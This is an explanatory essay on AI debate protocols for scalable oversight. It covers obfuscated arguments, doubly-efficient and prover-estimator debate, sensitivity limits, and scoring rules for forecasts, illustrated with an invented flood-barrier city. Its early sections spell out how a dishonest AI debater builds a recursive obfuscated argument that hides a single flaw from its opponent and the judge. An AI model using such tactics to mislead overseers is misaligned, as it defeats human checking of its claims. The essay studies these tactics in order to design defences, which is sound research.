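Barnes and Christiano describe a strategy in which the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. The subclaim has to be substantial enough that assuming it, even falsely, would help prove the answer, and it should sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each of these claims using the same strategy.

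In the invented city, the dishonest adviser might say that the tide will run through the open gates at more than one metre a second, and that a tide this fast will keep them clear of silt. The opponent knows the gates will silt up, so at least one claim is false, but it may not know which. The dishonest adviser then supports the claim about the tide with a claim about how deep the channel will stay, supports that with another claim, and so on. After many rounds, the adviser is either defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that it can easily defend a false claim.

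The recipe also works in formal logic, where one can check exactly where the flaw is. Here "X ⇒ Y" means "if X, then Y", which logicians count as false only when X is true and Y is false. Let F be the false claim that the debater has to defend. The debater picks some A that is 50% likely to be true and makes two claims:

- Claim 1: A
- Claim 2: A ⇒ F

Together these imply F. Since F is false, claim 2 is false if A is true, and claim 1 is false if A is false. The debater now picks B and C, each also 50% likely to be true, and splits both claims again:

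- Claim 1.1: B ⇒ A
- Claim 1.2: (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- Claim 2.1: C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- Claim 2.2: (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Claims 1.1 and 1.2 together imply claim 1, and claims 2.1 and 2.2 together imply claim 2, so the argument is logically valid. However, exactly one of these four supporting claims is false.

| What is in fact the case | The false leaf | Why it is false |
|---|---|---|
| A is true, C is true | 2.1 | C is true, but A ⇒ F is false |
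| A is true, C is false | 2.2 | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) is true because C is false, but A ⇒ F is false |
| A is false, B is true | 1.1 | B is true, but A is false |
| A is false, B is false | 1.2 | B ⇒ A is true because B is false, but A is false |

If A, B and C are independent, all four cases are equally likely. An opponent who doesn't know whether A, B and C are true can only give each leaf a 75% chance of being true. A third round of splitting gives eight leaves with an 87.5% chance each. After ten rounds there are 1,024 leaves, each 99.9% likely to be true, and the conclusion is still certainly false.

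### Why length makes it worse

If an argument has one flaw among n steps and nobody has any evidence about where it is, each step has a 1/n chance of being the flawed one. That is 2% for an argument of 50 steps and 0.2% for one of 500. So the longer the argument, the less the two debaters disagree about any single step, even though the opponent is just as sure that the conclusion is wrong.

Suppose a judge checks ten randomly chosen steps of an argument and objects to the argument if any step looks wrong. Suppose also that a flawed argument has exactly one flaw, that the judge always recognises the flaw when checking that step, and that the judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly objecting to each sound step checked.

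If a judge checks ten random steps of an argument, always catches a flawed step among them, and wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, the judge will object to a sound argument 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%, of the time, however long it is. If an argument has 50 steps and one is flawed, there is a 20% chance that the judge checks the flawed step. Otherwise, the judge still objects by mistake 18.3% of the time, so the total chance of an objection is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.183, or 34.6%. With 500 steps, the chance of checking the flawed step falls to 2% and the total chance of an objection falls to 19.9%.

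| Argument | Chance that the judge objects |
|---|---|
| Sound, any length | 18.3% |
| One flaw in 50 steps | 34.6% |
| One flaw in 500 steps | 19.9% |

If half the arguments the judge sees are flawed, a 50-step argument that draws an objection has a 65% chance of being flawed. For a 500-step argument the chance is 52%, so the trainer learns almost nothing from the objection.

Checking more steps does little to help a judge tell flawed arguments from sound ones. A judge who checks 50 of the 500 steps will object to 67.2% of flawed arguments but also to 63.6% of sound ones, and no other number of checks makes this gap noticeably larger. A judge who checks all 500 will wrongly object to about ten steps in a sound argument and will object to about eleven in a flawed one, with no way to tell which of the eleven is the real flaw.

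These assumptions are optimistic in one respect, because a judge won't always recognise a flaw. If the judge misses it half the time, the figure for the 50-step argument falls from 34.6% to 26.3%.

A judge who never made mistakes would do better, but only up to a point. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit for any argument in which all n leaf claims must be true. The flaw can always be placed so that m checks raise the judge's chance of telling the flawed argument from a sound one by at most m/n. In that case, ten checks add at most 20 percentage points when there are 50 leaf claims, and at most two when there are 500. The limit holds even if the judge can see the whole tree and has an honest debater to help, as long as the judge can only learn whether a leaf is true by asking for a judgement on it.

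Several flaws are easier to find than one, but a long argument can still hide them. Barnes and colleagues note that an honest debater who picks a half of the argument at random loses about half the remaining flaws each time. With eight flaws among 1,024 steps, about one will be left after three picks, but it takes ten picks to reach a single step, which has only a 0.8% chance of being flawed.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a search to find even one flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only when many of its steps are wrong. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

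### What changes when the argument is about the future

Barnes and Christiano studied physics puzzles, not forecasts. Their results give reasons to expect obfuscation to be harder to deal with in arguments about the future, but most of these reasons are inferences that their experiments didn't test.

Nobody can yet check the final claims in a debate about a long-term plan by observation. In the ice cube debate, anyone could check the answer by melting one, and the experimenters knew the right answers before the debates began, so they could tell when a judge had made a mistake. A debate about the barrier might end with the claim that a future council will still pay for upkeep in year 25. If the judge gets this wrong, nobody will find out for 25 years. Until then, the trainer can't measure how often the judge objects to sound forecasts or misses bad ones, and can't tell an honest win from an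 obfuscated one.

Confidence of 99% is also rarely justified for a forecast. Even if all 60 large structures on clay like the invented city's had stayed level, 99% confidence wouldn't be justified, because a true rate of 96% would produce a perfect record nearly 9% of the time. Judges will probably also make more mistakes on forecasts than on physics, though this is an inference rather than a calculation. If they wrongly object to 10% of sound steps instead of 2%, they will reject 65.1% of sound arguments and 72.1% of arguments with one flaw in 50 steps.

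Sound plans are also long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano observed this about honest arguments in physics, though only in a few trees. Extending the observation to plans is an inference, but a safe one, since the barrier needs all ten of its steps. A judge who distrusted every long chain of requirements would never approve a barrier.

A plan can also be bad without containing a false step. Suppose each of the barrier's ten steps has a 94% chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, but its advocate claims 97%. The plan's real chance of success is 54%, below the 57% it needs, but the advocate's figures give 74%. The judge would need roughly 200 past cases to tell 97% from 94%. If the advocate splits the plan into 100 steps, it can get about the same result by claiming 99.7% for each when the truth is 99.4%. The judge would then need roughly 2,000 past cases to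 tell the two apart.

Barnes and colleagues describe a similar trick with counting. A debater who wants to overstate a total splits the excess evenly between two halves of the count, and keeps splitting until the excess in each part is smaller than anyone's uncertainty about that part. The trick works just as well for understating losses. Suppose both advisers expect flood losses of $500 million behind the dikes over thirty years, but one of them claims $470 million. The debate will end with a disagreement of $1 million about a single year, when neither adviser could predict that year's losses to within $10 million.

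Finally, forecasting skill often comes from patterns that a debater can't lay out as an argument. In the invented city, the honest adviser knows from the many similar harbours that have silted up that the gates will jam, but this may not help it decide whether the tide will run at more than one metre a second. Barnes and Christiano expect trouble in this situation, where the debater's concepts let it answer the original question quickly but don't help it find the flaw in an argument built from other concepts. Their experiments can't show how bad the trouble is, because the team avoided questions that debaters could answer only from observation, like the one about slinkies.

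### Writing the whole argument out

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's update suggested that each debater should first write out its full argument in language the judge can follow, instead of the debate exploring only part of the argument tree. The opponent can then quote any unsupported passage.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes doubly-efficient debate, a formal version of debate in which one debater writes out every step of the argument and the other points to a step it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is, and the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it would take to solve the problem. The honest debater can find the flaw because it can see every step and each one is simple enough to check.

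The drawback is that the argument becomes very long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that writes software. It would have to explain every piece of its code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection in advance. The barrier's advocate would have to do the same for every pile, contract and weather model.

This may be impossible if the system relies on shortcuts learned in training. It might answer a question in a few steps that people can't follow, while an argument they could follow would be as long as its training data. If the debaters write out the short version and expand only the step in dispute, the opponent has to choose that step without seeing the reasoning behind it. The dishonest debater can then again arrange the answers so that exactly one is wrong and neither side knows which.

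In the discussion under the update, the reader was told that writing everything out works, and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but only for arguments short enough to write down. Barnes and Christiano also point out that a complicated debate may be unnecessary if a trainer can check every step. The debaters can write out their proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human checker can read them.

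Even when everything is written out, the judge still can't check a forecast. Doubly-efficient debate allows for uncertain judgements by having a debater state the probability that the judge would answer yes. But this is a probability about the judge's opinion, and the judge may be wrong about the silt in the invented city.

### Learning the prior

Barnes and Christiano hoped that a different method could handle knowledge that comes from patterns. Christiano called it "learning the prior", and Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. The model writes what it has learned in notes that people can read, and people then use the notes to answer the question.

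Her example is a model that has to recognise breeds of dog. In the labelled photographs every husky is standing on snow, but in the new ones some are on grass. An ordinary image model might learn that white pixels at the bottom of the picture mean "husky", because this rule fits the labelled photographs perfectly. People would find it much more plausible that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. The method uses this human sense of what is plausible. It searches for the notes z that give the highest value of

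log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

Here P(z) is how plausible people find the notes before looking at the data. P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that people with the notes would assign to the correct label yᵢ for photograph xᵢ. The sum covers all the labelled photographs. Nobody could ask people about every possible set of notes, so the trainer uses models that imitate people's answers. People then use the best notes to label some of the new photographs, and a final model learns to imitate their labelling.

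For the invented city, the photographs would be a century of tide and silt records from many harbours, and the notes would explain how harbours silt up. Engineers would use the notes to forecast what will happen at the barrier's gates. If a rule in the notes held only because the sea level had barely changed, the engineers might notice, just as people notice that snow doesn't make a dog a husky. Because the engineers forecast from the notes, the notes have to contain the knowledge they need, whereas a debater can leave the real reason for its belief out of its argument.

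Barnes says the notes might be far too long to read. She hopes something like debate could help people use them, but says this could bring back obfuscated arguments, since a debater might misrepresent a long text in ways nobody can identify. She adds that it is hard to search through all possible texts for the best one.

The biggest problem is that some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Barnes suggests replacing the text with a neural network and labels for what each part detects, such as dog ears. Someone then has to check that the labels are right. She calls the scheme "more of a research proposal than an algorithm" and describes no experiment with a trained model.

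### Objecting to how the argument is built

The honest debater could also stop looking for the flaw and argue that the whole argument is suspicious. Barnes and Christiano give an example where this should work. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. The honest debater says it has prime factors smaller than itself and cites a standard test that proves this without finding them. The dishonest debater says there are none, because there is no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but to identify the false one each time the dishonest debater splits the range again, it would have to find the factors, which is far harder than running the test.

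The dishonest debater can reply that the proof behind the test must have a flaw somewhere. But the honest debater may be able to convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than finding factors. If the proof had a flaw, someone should be able to show it, even though nobody should expect either debater to find the factors.

The physics trees had no such obvious difference. When a reader suggested a debate about whether an argument is obfuscated, the reply was that this was "the obvious next step", but that the reasons for calling an argument obfuscated might be hard to defend. An expert who has solved many similar problems might say only that one approach feels messy and another feels clean. The opponent can say that the honest argument feels messy too, and the judge has no experience with which to decide between them.

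*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes a test that wouldn't depend on the expert's feelings. The honest debater multiplies two primes of its own, so it knows the factors of the new number. It then asks a fresh copy of its opponent, which hasn't seen the debate, where those factors lie. If the copy gets it wrong, this is evidence that the opponent can't know where RSA-2048 has no factors.

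This requires test problems that have known answers and look just like the real ones, and for some kinds of problem these are too hard to make. The copy can also admit that it doesn't know. The judge then needs a reason to believe that the two problems are equally hard, and the researchers didn't know how to express that in a useful way. For the silted gates, the honest adviser could use the early records of an older harbour and hide what happened later. Its opponent could reply that this harbour is different, and the judge would again have to decide whether the two places are alike.

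Li and colleagues later turned the suspicion into a rule about structure, under which a debater can win by showing that a few small errors in the subclaims would overturn the conclusion, even without finding an actual error. An argument that needs all of its n steps to be true is as fragile as an argument of that length can be, so the dishonest case for clear gates loses if it takes that form. But a true argument of the same form also loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept a similar limitation in their own protocol, which can't tell true arguments from false ones when both are this fragile. The honest case for a ten-step barrier therefore has to take another form.

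## Debate rules that rule out fragile arguments

An obfuscated argument wins because the rules require its opponent to say where the flaw is. Researchers have tried to fix this either by making every step of the argument visible or by asking the opponent for something easier than the location of the flaw, such as a probability. When the steps are uncertain, both approaches have to limit how far a few small errors can change the conclusion.

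### Every step in view

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out an argument, Bob disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step. Whoever is right about it wins. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) had in mind documents such as contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and it would be too expensive for experts to read every draft a model writes in training. Their rules also cover plans, since Alice can propose a plan, justify each part, and then defend the plan and the justification together. The proof requires only that people could have checked the whole justification given enough time.

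When a step is a matter of opinion, Alice gives a probability. In one example, she reviews studies of caffeine and learning and must leave out any with clear flaws. She says there is a 75% chance that a human rater would find a clear flaw in one study. If Bob challenges this, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

This version also helps with noisy simulations, which Irving and colleagues had left as an open problem. A debater who describes thirty years of weather can no longer choose thirty calm years. Instead, she states the chance that a year is calm, and a random number between 0 and 1 determines whether it is. Each side supplies a number, and the random number is the part of their sum after the decimal point, so neither side controls it. If Alice says 90%, the year is calm whenever the result is 0.9 or less. Bob can still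 dispute the 90%, but the judge can compare it only with present opinion.

Small errors about uncertain steps can still add up, as they did when the barrier's advocate slightly overstated all ten steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use a number K, the largest factor by which errors about single steps can grow by the time they reach the conclusion. For an argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps, K can be as high as 1,000, and the number of human judgements grows with the square of K. With the constants in the written protocol, the disputed step needs millions of judgements even when K is 1, so nobody could run the protocol as it stands, but the theorem is useful for showing how the number of judgements grows.

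### Probabilities instead of a search for the flaw

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate, which again splits a claim and follows one branch, so nobody has to write out the whole case for a barrier.

Alice, the prover, states her answer as a claim, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that it is true. Alice says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims. Bob estimates a probability for each subclaim, given the answers to the earlier ones. Alice then picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

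The score depends on how Bob's new probabilities compare with the one he gave before. If they imply a higher chance and Alice said "too low", she gains and Bob loses the same amount. If she named the wrong direction, she loses. In the last round, the judge decides the claim directly, and the score depends on how Bob's probability compares with that verdict. The stakes rise each round. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average if Bob finds her answer more probable.

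The dishonest adviser in the invented city argues in fifty steps that the barrier's gates will stay clear of silt. Bob knows they will jam, so he gives the conclusion a 0% chance. He thinks exactly one step is false but has no idea which, so he gives each step 98%. If Alice doesn't know either, she can't expect to gain from his ignorance. If she picks a step at random and calls 98% too low, she has 49 chances in 50 of gaining 2 points and one chance in 50 of losing 98, which averages out to zero.

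This is the idea behind the protocol's soundness, the guarantee that lying doesn't help a debater. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who keeps her average gain from false claims close to zero without needing much more computation than she does. The proof shows only that a small enough Bob exists. It doesn't give trainers a way to build him, because it constructs him by correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has. His size may also grow exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round. For ten subclaims, the bound in the proof contains a factor of about a billion, so each round has to split the claim into only a few parts.

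The other guarantee is completeness, which means that an honest Alice who can answer all her subclaims correctly can earn a positive reward against any Bob. If Bob denies a true claim, he must either contradict himself in a later round or disagree with the judge in the last one. Alice then gains more than she lost earlier, because later rounds have higher stakes.

Completeness holds only for stable arguments. Suppose five subclaims are all true and together prove Alice's claim, but Bob gives the claim only a 20% chance. If the claim needs all five, Bob can say there is an 80% chance that exactly one is false and that he can't tell which. He then gives each subclaim an 84% chance, so he is off by only 16 points on whichever one Alice picks. If any three of the five are enough, he has to say there is an 80% chance that at least three are false. He then gives the subclaims at most a 52% chance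 on average, so Alice can pick one on which he is off by at least 48 points.

In July 2026 the researchers corrected their main theorem and changed the definition of stability. The 2025 definition required that if all of Bob's conditional probabilities were off by less than some small amount ε, his probability for the conclusion had to be off by less than half of ε. But Bob can make his errors coincide by giving a 10% chance that all five subclaims are false together. He is then 10 percentage points off on each subclaim and on the conclusion, however redundant the argument is. His conditional probabilities are badly wrong only in the unlikely case where an earlier subclaim has already turned out false, and the old definition didn't cover that case.

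The corrected proof uses the overall probability Bob assigns to each subclaim and allows the error to grow by a factor ρ, which is at least 1, at each level. When the claim needs all five subclaims, ρ is 5, so a 16-point error becomes 80 points. When any three are enough, ρ is 5/3. If the stake in the last round is 1 and the argument has d levels, an honest Alice can guarantee herself an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). With three levels, that is 0.13 when ρ is 5/3 but only 0.0016 when ρ is 5. Alice is still rewarded for honesty in the fragile argument, but a trainer would struggle to distinguish that reward from normal variation during training.

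The guarantee against lying also holds on average over many questions, and it assumes that Bob has adapted to how Alice argues. An average guarantee is enough for training, but it gives little assurance to a council voting on one barrier.

### Rejecting a decomposition that is too sensitive

Li and colleagues published simpler rules in October 2026, with a guarantee for every question. Alice answers yes or no to the main claim, splits it into subclaims and says which of those are true. A rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote, turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim. Bob first calculates how easily a few wrong subclaims could overturn Alice's conclusion. If the result is above the trainer's limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with odds that depend on the structure of the argument, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in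 the next round. When the debate reaches a leaf claim, the judge decides it, and Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer. Otherwise Bob wins.

Bob doesn't have to know anything about silt to play this well. He only has to understand how the argument fits together.

He calculates the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Li and colleagues explain it with a claim that is true if a majority of the published papers on a question are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers are correct and support it, so she must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. When Bob picks at random from the two thirds, his chance of finding a lie is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four, so ρ is 4. If Alice had said that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single lie could reverse the majority. Bob would have only one chance in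 50 of finding it, so ρ would be 50.

A claim that is an AND of n subclaims is true only if all n are true. If one subclaim is false, it could be any of the n. Bob's chance of picking it is 1/n, so ρ is n.

For other rules, Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ that is zero or more. He has to choose the weights so that they add up to at least 1 in every set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn Alice's conclusion. Then

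ρ = the smallest possible value of t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ, where tᵢ is the subclaim's weight. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, correcting all the subclaims she answered wrongly would reverse it. Any set of subclaims with this property has a total weight of at least 1, so Bob picks one of her wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ. The corrected paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues shows that the same ρ limits how fast errors grow in prover-estimator debate.

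If Bob picks a subclaim that Alice has answered wrongly, she starts the next round defending another wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies. The 1/ρ chances multiply, so after d rounds the probability that Alice loses is at least ρ^(−d). An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument never loses. Each side therefore does best by following the rules honestly, whatever the other side does, but in prover-estimator debate Bob's best play depends on how Alice plays.

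A liar may still win most of the debates, since ρ^(−d) is often small. The trainer therefore has to run many debates, and better rules would not avoid this. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound that includes, as a special case, the earlier limit of m/n for m checks of an argument that needs all n leaf claims. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then m questions to the judge improve the chance of telling a true conclusion from a false one by at most m/ρ^d. Being right at least 90% of the time, both when the conclusion is true and when it is false, takes at least 0.8 × ρ^d questions.

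### Redundant plans and conjunctive plans

The invented city might consider five smaller measures, such as pumps, storage basins, higher quays, a lock gate and floodproof ground floors. If the city stays dry only when all five work, ρ is 5. If any three are enough and Alice claims that all five will work, her conclusion that the city stays dry can be false only if at least three of her claims are false. Bob then has at least a 3/5 chance of picking a false claim at random, so ρ is 5/3.

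The difference grows with depth. If the claims below split the same way for three levels, Bob's guaranteed chance of catching a lie is (1/5)³, or 0.8%, when all five measures must work, and (3/5)³, or 21.6%, when three are enough. For a 95% chance of catching a false case at least once, the trainer would need 373 debates about the first package and 13 about the second. By the lower bound, a judge who wants to be right 90% of the time has to decide at least 100 leaf claims for the first package and four for the second.

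Spare measures help only if Alice claims that they work. If any k true subclaims are enough to establish her conclusion and she claims that m are true, her conclusion is false only when at least m − k + 1 of those m are false. This gives ρ = m/(m − k + 1).

| Measures needed | Measures Alice says will work | ρ | Guaranteed chance of a catch at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.7% |
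| 3 | 4 | 2 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 5 | 5/3 | 21.6% |

So redundant plans take fewer debates to verify than conjunctive ones. The barrier needs all ten of its steps, so its ρ is 10. If the trainer has set the limit at 4, Alice loses as soon as Bob finishes his calculation, however sound her case is. Raising the limit to 10 would let her argue. But with three levels like this, Bob's guaranteed chance of catching a lie would be one in a thousand, and the trainer would need about 3,000 debates to be 95% sure of catching one.

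The dikes may do no better. If they consist of 40 sections and a breach in any one floods the city, the claim that they will hold has a ρ of 40. A defeat under these rules is therefore no evidence that a plan is bad, since it may only mean that the judge can't check the case for it with reasonable effort. If trainers use the rules anyway, they will reward AI systems for recommending plans with redundancy. A city may want that, since such plans are also more likely to work when something unexpected happens, but it could end up paying for five measures when a single barrier would have been better.

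Backups for individual steps make the plan more likely to succeed, but they don't make the argument for it easier to check. Earlier, they raised the barrier's chance of success from 35% to 60%. Suppose Alice now claims that all ten steps and all ten backups will work. If one step and its backup both fail, two of her twenty claims are false, so Bob's chance of picking a false one is still one in ten and ρ is still 10.

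Alice can also look for redundancy in the evidence. Any three of five kinds of evidence might be enough to show that the ground will bear the foundations: borings, load tests, a seismic survey, the record of a nearby bridge and the behaviour of the old quay. If every step of the barrier had support of this kind on two further levels, Bob's guaranteed chance of a catch would be 1/10 × 3/5 × 3/5, or 3.6%. That is 36 times as high as one in a thousand, but most of the remaining difficulty comes from the ten steps at the top, and evidence about single steps can't remove it.

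*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the 2025 protocol, describes a systematic way to add such evidence. It borrows a technique that John von Neumann used to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. The debaters take a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence instead of relying on one human judgement. This works only if the pieces are independent, and nothing in the protocol checks that they are. If one laboratory tested all the soil with a faulty instrument, five reports of firm clay would be little better evidence than one.

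Using majority votes to create stability also weakens the safety guarantee. Normally, Alice loses if her argument isn't stable, so the harm from instability is that the council misses some good advice. With majority votes, Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on the evidence being independent. If five witnesses share the same mistake, a false claim can win.

The best way to defend a conjunctive plan may be to avoid going through its steps. Alice could argue that the barrier will probably work because at least three of five assessments support this, including the record of similar projects, the price an insurer asks and the view of an outside engineer. This argument has a low ρ even though the plan has ten steps that must all succeed. But it assumes that three favourable assessments are enough to settle the question. Li and colleagues take such a rule as given. Their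 proofs require everyone to agree on the rule at the start, and require it to give the right answer whenever the subclaims are right. A judge can often confirm that in a mathematical argument, but to confirm that three assessments are enough for a barrier, or three measures for a harbour, the judge would have to forecast storms.

### What happens to sound arguments

Elizabeth Barnes, who had encountered obfuscated arguments in the physics debates, was impressed by the mathematics of prover-estimator debate. But in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, she wrote that the protocol shouldn't be "a substantial update" on whether such arguments are a problem for methods that split claims. A judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She thinks the hard part has always been accepting honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones, and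 she doesn't think the protocol solves the examples she and Christiano published.

Jacob Pfau replied that the result should matter to people who hadn't realised that obfuscation threatens only completeness. He has a point, because a proof that obfuscation need not let liars win is useful. But Barnes's objection matters more for the barrier. The council can avoid a bad barrier by never building one, but it wants to recognise a good barrier, and the case for a good one is likely to be fragile.

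Barnes also pointed out that the 2025 definition of stability excluded every argument in which errors can accumulate, including conjunctive ones. The corrected theorem allows errors to grow but reduces the honest side's guaranteed reward. For a plan with ten steps on each of three levels, that reward is only one ten-thousandth of the final stake.

She sees two reasons for hope. The first is that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, or hard to construct for most claims. The honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. The second is that a protocol might be able to identify cases where the debaters would know which branch contains a flaw if there were one. For example, an engineer who has watched many barriers fail may have a good idea of where to look, even when the written argument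 has a high ρ.

The lower bound doesn't rule this out, because it assumes an honest Bob who has no experience of his own and knows only what the judge tells him about the leaf claims. Li and colleagues ask whether Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice could help, but nobody has yet turned that idea into debate rules with a proof that they work.

A reader asked what happens in prover-estimator debate if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes both sides have similar abilities and the same rules of thumb, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is a stronger model, she may steer the debate in ways Bob can't counter. The invented city would therefore be unwise to use its best system to defend the barrier and a weaker one to estimate the probabilities.

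### A first attempt to train the two roles

The proofs describe what perfect or nearly perfect players would do. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play prover-estimator debate and found that the models hardly learned anything.

The experiment used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of several thousand words and multiple-choice questions. Each debate began with the claim that a certain answer was correct. The prover split this claim into subclaims, the estimator assigned each a probability, and the prover chose one to pursue. Two larger commercial models, rather than people, judged the last claim by majority vote over several checks. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model with about a billion parameters.

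Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates on each claim. After every round the researchers adjusted the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the verdicts. They updated the prover by reinforcement learning, but only every fifth round. This follows the theory, in which Bob should have time to adapt to Alice's current way of arguing before she changes it.

The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of its distance from the original model was almost flat, so an untrained prover would probably have behaved much the same. Models with three and eight billion parameters didn't do clearly better. Their provers' rewards stayed near zero, and the largest model took four days for 120 rounds.

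A transcript from the three-billion-parameter model suggests why. The first subclaim didn't represent the original claim, and the next wasn't directly connected to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, although it had access to the passage. If the subclaims don't bear on the claim, a verdict on the last one gives the trainer very little evidence about whether the original answer was right.

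Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, not merely a result of small scale. In their view, rules that make honesty the best strategy may still fail to teach it to models that learn by gradual adjustment. That is plausible, but their experiment can't distinguish it from simpler explanations. As they acknowledge, the models were small, the trees were shallow and the training didn't reward sensible decompositions. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol is meant to solve. The trial shows that trainers can't assume models will learn the good behaviour described in the proofs. It provides little evidence about what much stronger models would learn, and none about forecasts, since every question had a known answer.

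### When the last claim is a forecast

In all three protocols, the judge's verdict on the last claim counts as the truth. If an honest Alice in the invented city says that a future council will stop paying for the barrier's upkeep, and the judge thinks it will keep paying, Alice loses and the result counts as correct under the theorems. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already listed errors by the judge as an open problem.

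Occasional random mistakes do less harm when an argument is redundant. If the judge decides one leaf claim in ten wrongly, at random, an honest Alice loses 10% of her debates. At depth 3, a liar who faces only the guaranteed chance of being caught loses 10.6% when all five measures must work, and 27.3% when any three are enough. A trainer could easily notice the 17.3-point gap between honest and dishonest play in the second case, but would need tens of thousands of debates to be confident of the 0.6-point gap in the first.

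Redundancy doesn't help when all the subclaims are slightly wrong. In the earlier example, Alice gave each of the barrier's ten steps a 97% chance when the truth was 94%. All ten claims are false, so Bob is certain to pick a false one, whatever ρ is. But the judge has to tell 97% from 94%, which takes about 200 past cases. Fractional block sensitivity measures how hard it is to find a few false claims among many true ones, but not how hard it is to judge each claim.

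Mistakes that always go in the same direction are worse. In the discussion of the 2025 protocol, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people tended to find pleasant claims probable and unpleasant ones improbable. Irving called this "a big issue". He said such a bias can make the answer wrong even if somebody follows every branch of the argument, and then no shortcut through the branches can make it right. He added that some protocols might resist certain systematic errors, such as those of researchers who want to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

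Repeating the debate can make up for bad luck in Bob's choice of branch, but it can't correct the judge's optimism. A judge who believes every promise of future upkeep will accept the same false leaf claim in all 373 debates. City councils have a similar weakness when they judge their own projects.

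## Scoring forecasts whose outcomes come late or never

Even an unbiased judge can reward the wrong debater if the rules only count wins. Suppose the barrier's gates have a 98% chance of closing in a great storm. The honest adviser in the invented city says 98%, and its opponent says 99.99%. Barnes and Christiano point out that the opponent will win 98% of the time, because the higher figure looks better whenever the gates close. A trainer who rewards wins will teach both debaters to overstate their confidence, and the council will hear that the gates fail in one great storm out of 10,000 instead of one out of 50.

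### Rewarding the score instead of the win

Barnes and Christiano's solution is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster expects the best score by stating the probability it believes. One such rule is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm (ln) of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The best possible score is zero, and all others are negative. The two advisers can expect these average scores:

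- Honest (98%): 0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02 = −0.098
- Overconfident (99.99%): 0.98 × ln 0.9999 + 0.02 × ln 0.0001 = −0.184

Since debate is zero-sum, each side's reward is its own score minus the other's. The honest adviser loses 0.02 points when the gates close and gains 5.3 points when they jam, so it gains 0.086 points per storm on average. It still loses in nearly every storm, which is why Barnes and Christiano train debaters to maximise their expected score rather than their chance of winning.

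This reward takes a long time to show up. In half of all runs of 34 storms, the gates never jam, and in those runs the overconfident adviser always scores higher. A trainer would need about 300 storms, or 300 similar questions, before the honest adviser's average lead was twice its standard error (the typical error of an average from a sample that size).

The Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, is also proper, and lower is better. It gives the honest adviser an average of 0.0196 and the overconfident one 0.0200, so it barely penalizes a debater for ignoring a rare disaster. Its advantage is that the penalty for a wrong forecast is limited. Under the logarithmic score, a debater who says 100% and is wrong gets minus infinity, so trainers would have to forbid forecasts of 0% or 100%.

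*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) has each language model state a probability and a wager. The model's payout is the wager times its lead over a baseline set by the other models' forecasts, minus a penalty that grows with the square of the wager. A model therefore maximizes its expected payout by betting in proportion to its expected lead, and the wagers can serve as weights for combining the forecasts. In the invented city, an adviser with expertise in silt could bet heavily on the gates and very little on the budget. But like any proper scoring rule, the mechanism pays only once the outcome is known, which for flood losses is year 38, so the trainer has to score the advisers against something else to reward them this year.

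### The judge's own probability

The simplest substitute is the probability that the judge settles on after the debate. If the judge's figure is r and the debater's is q, the score is

r × ln q + (1 − r) × ln(1 − q)

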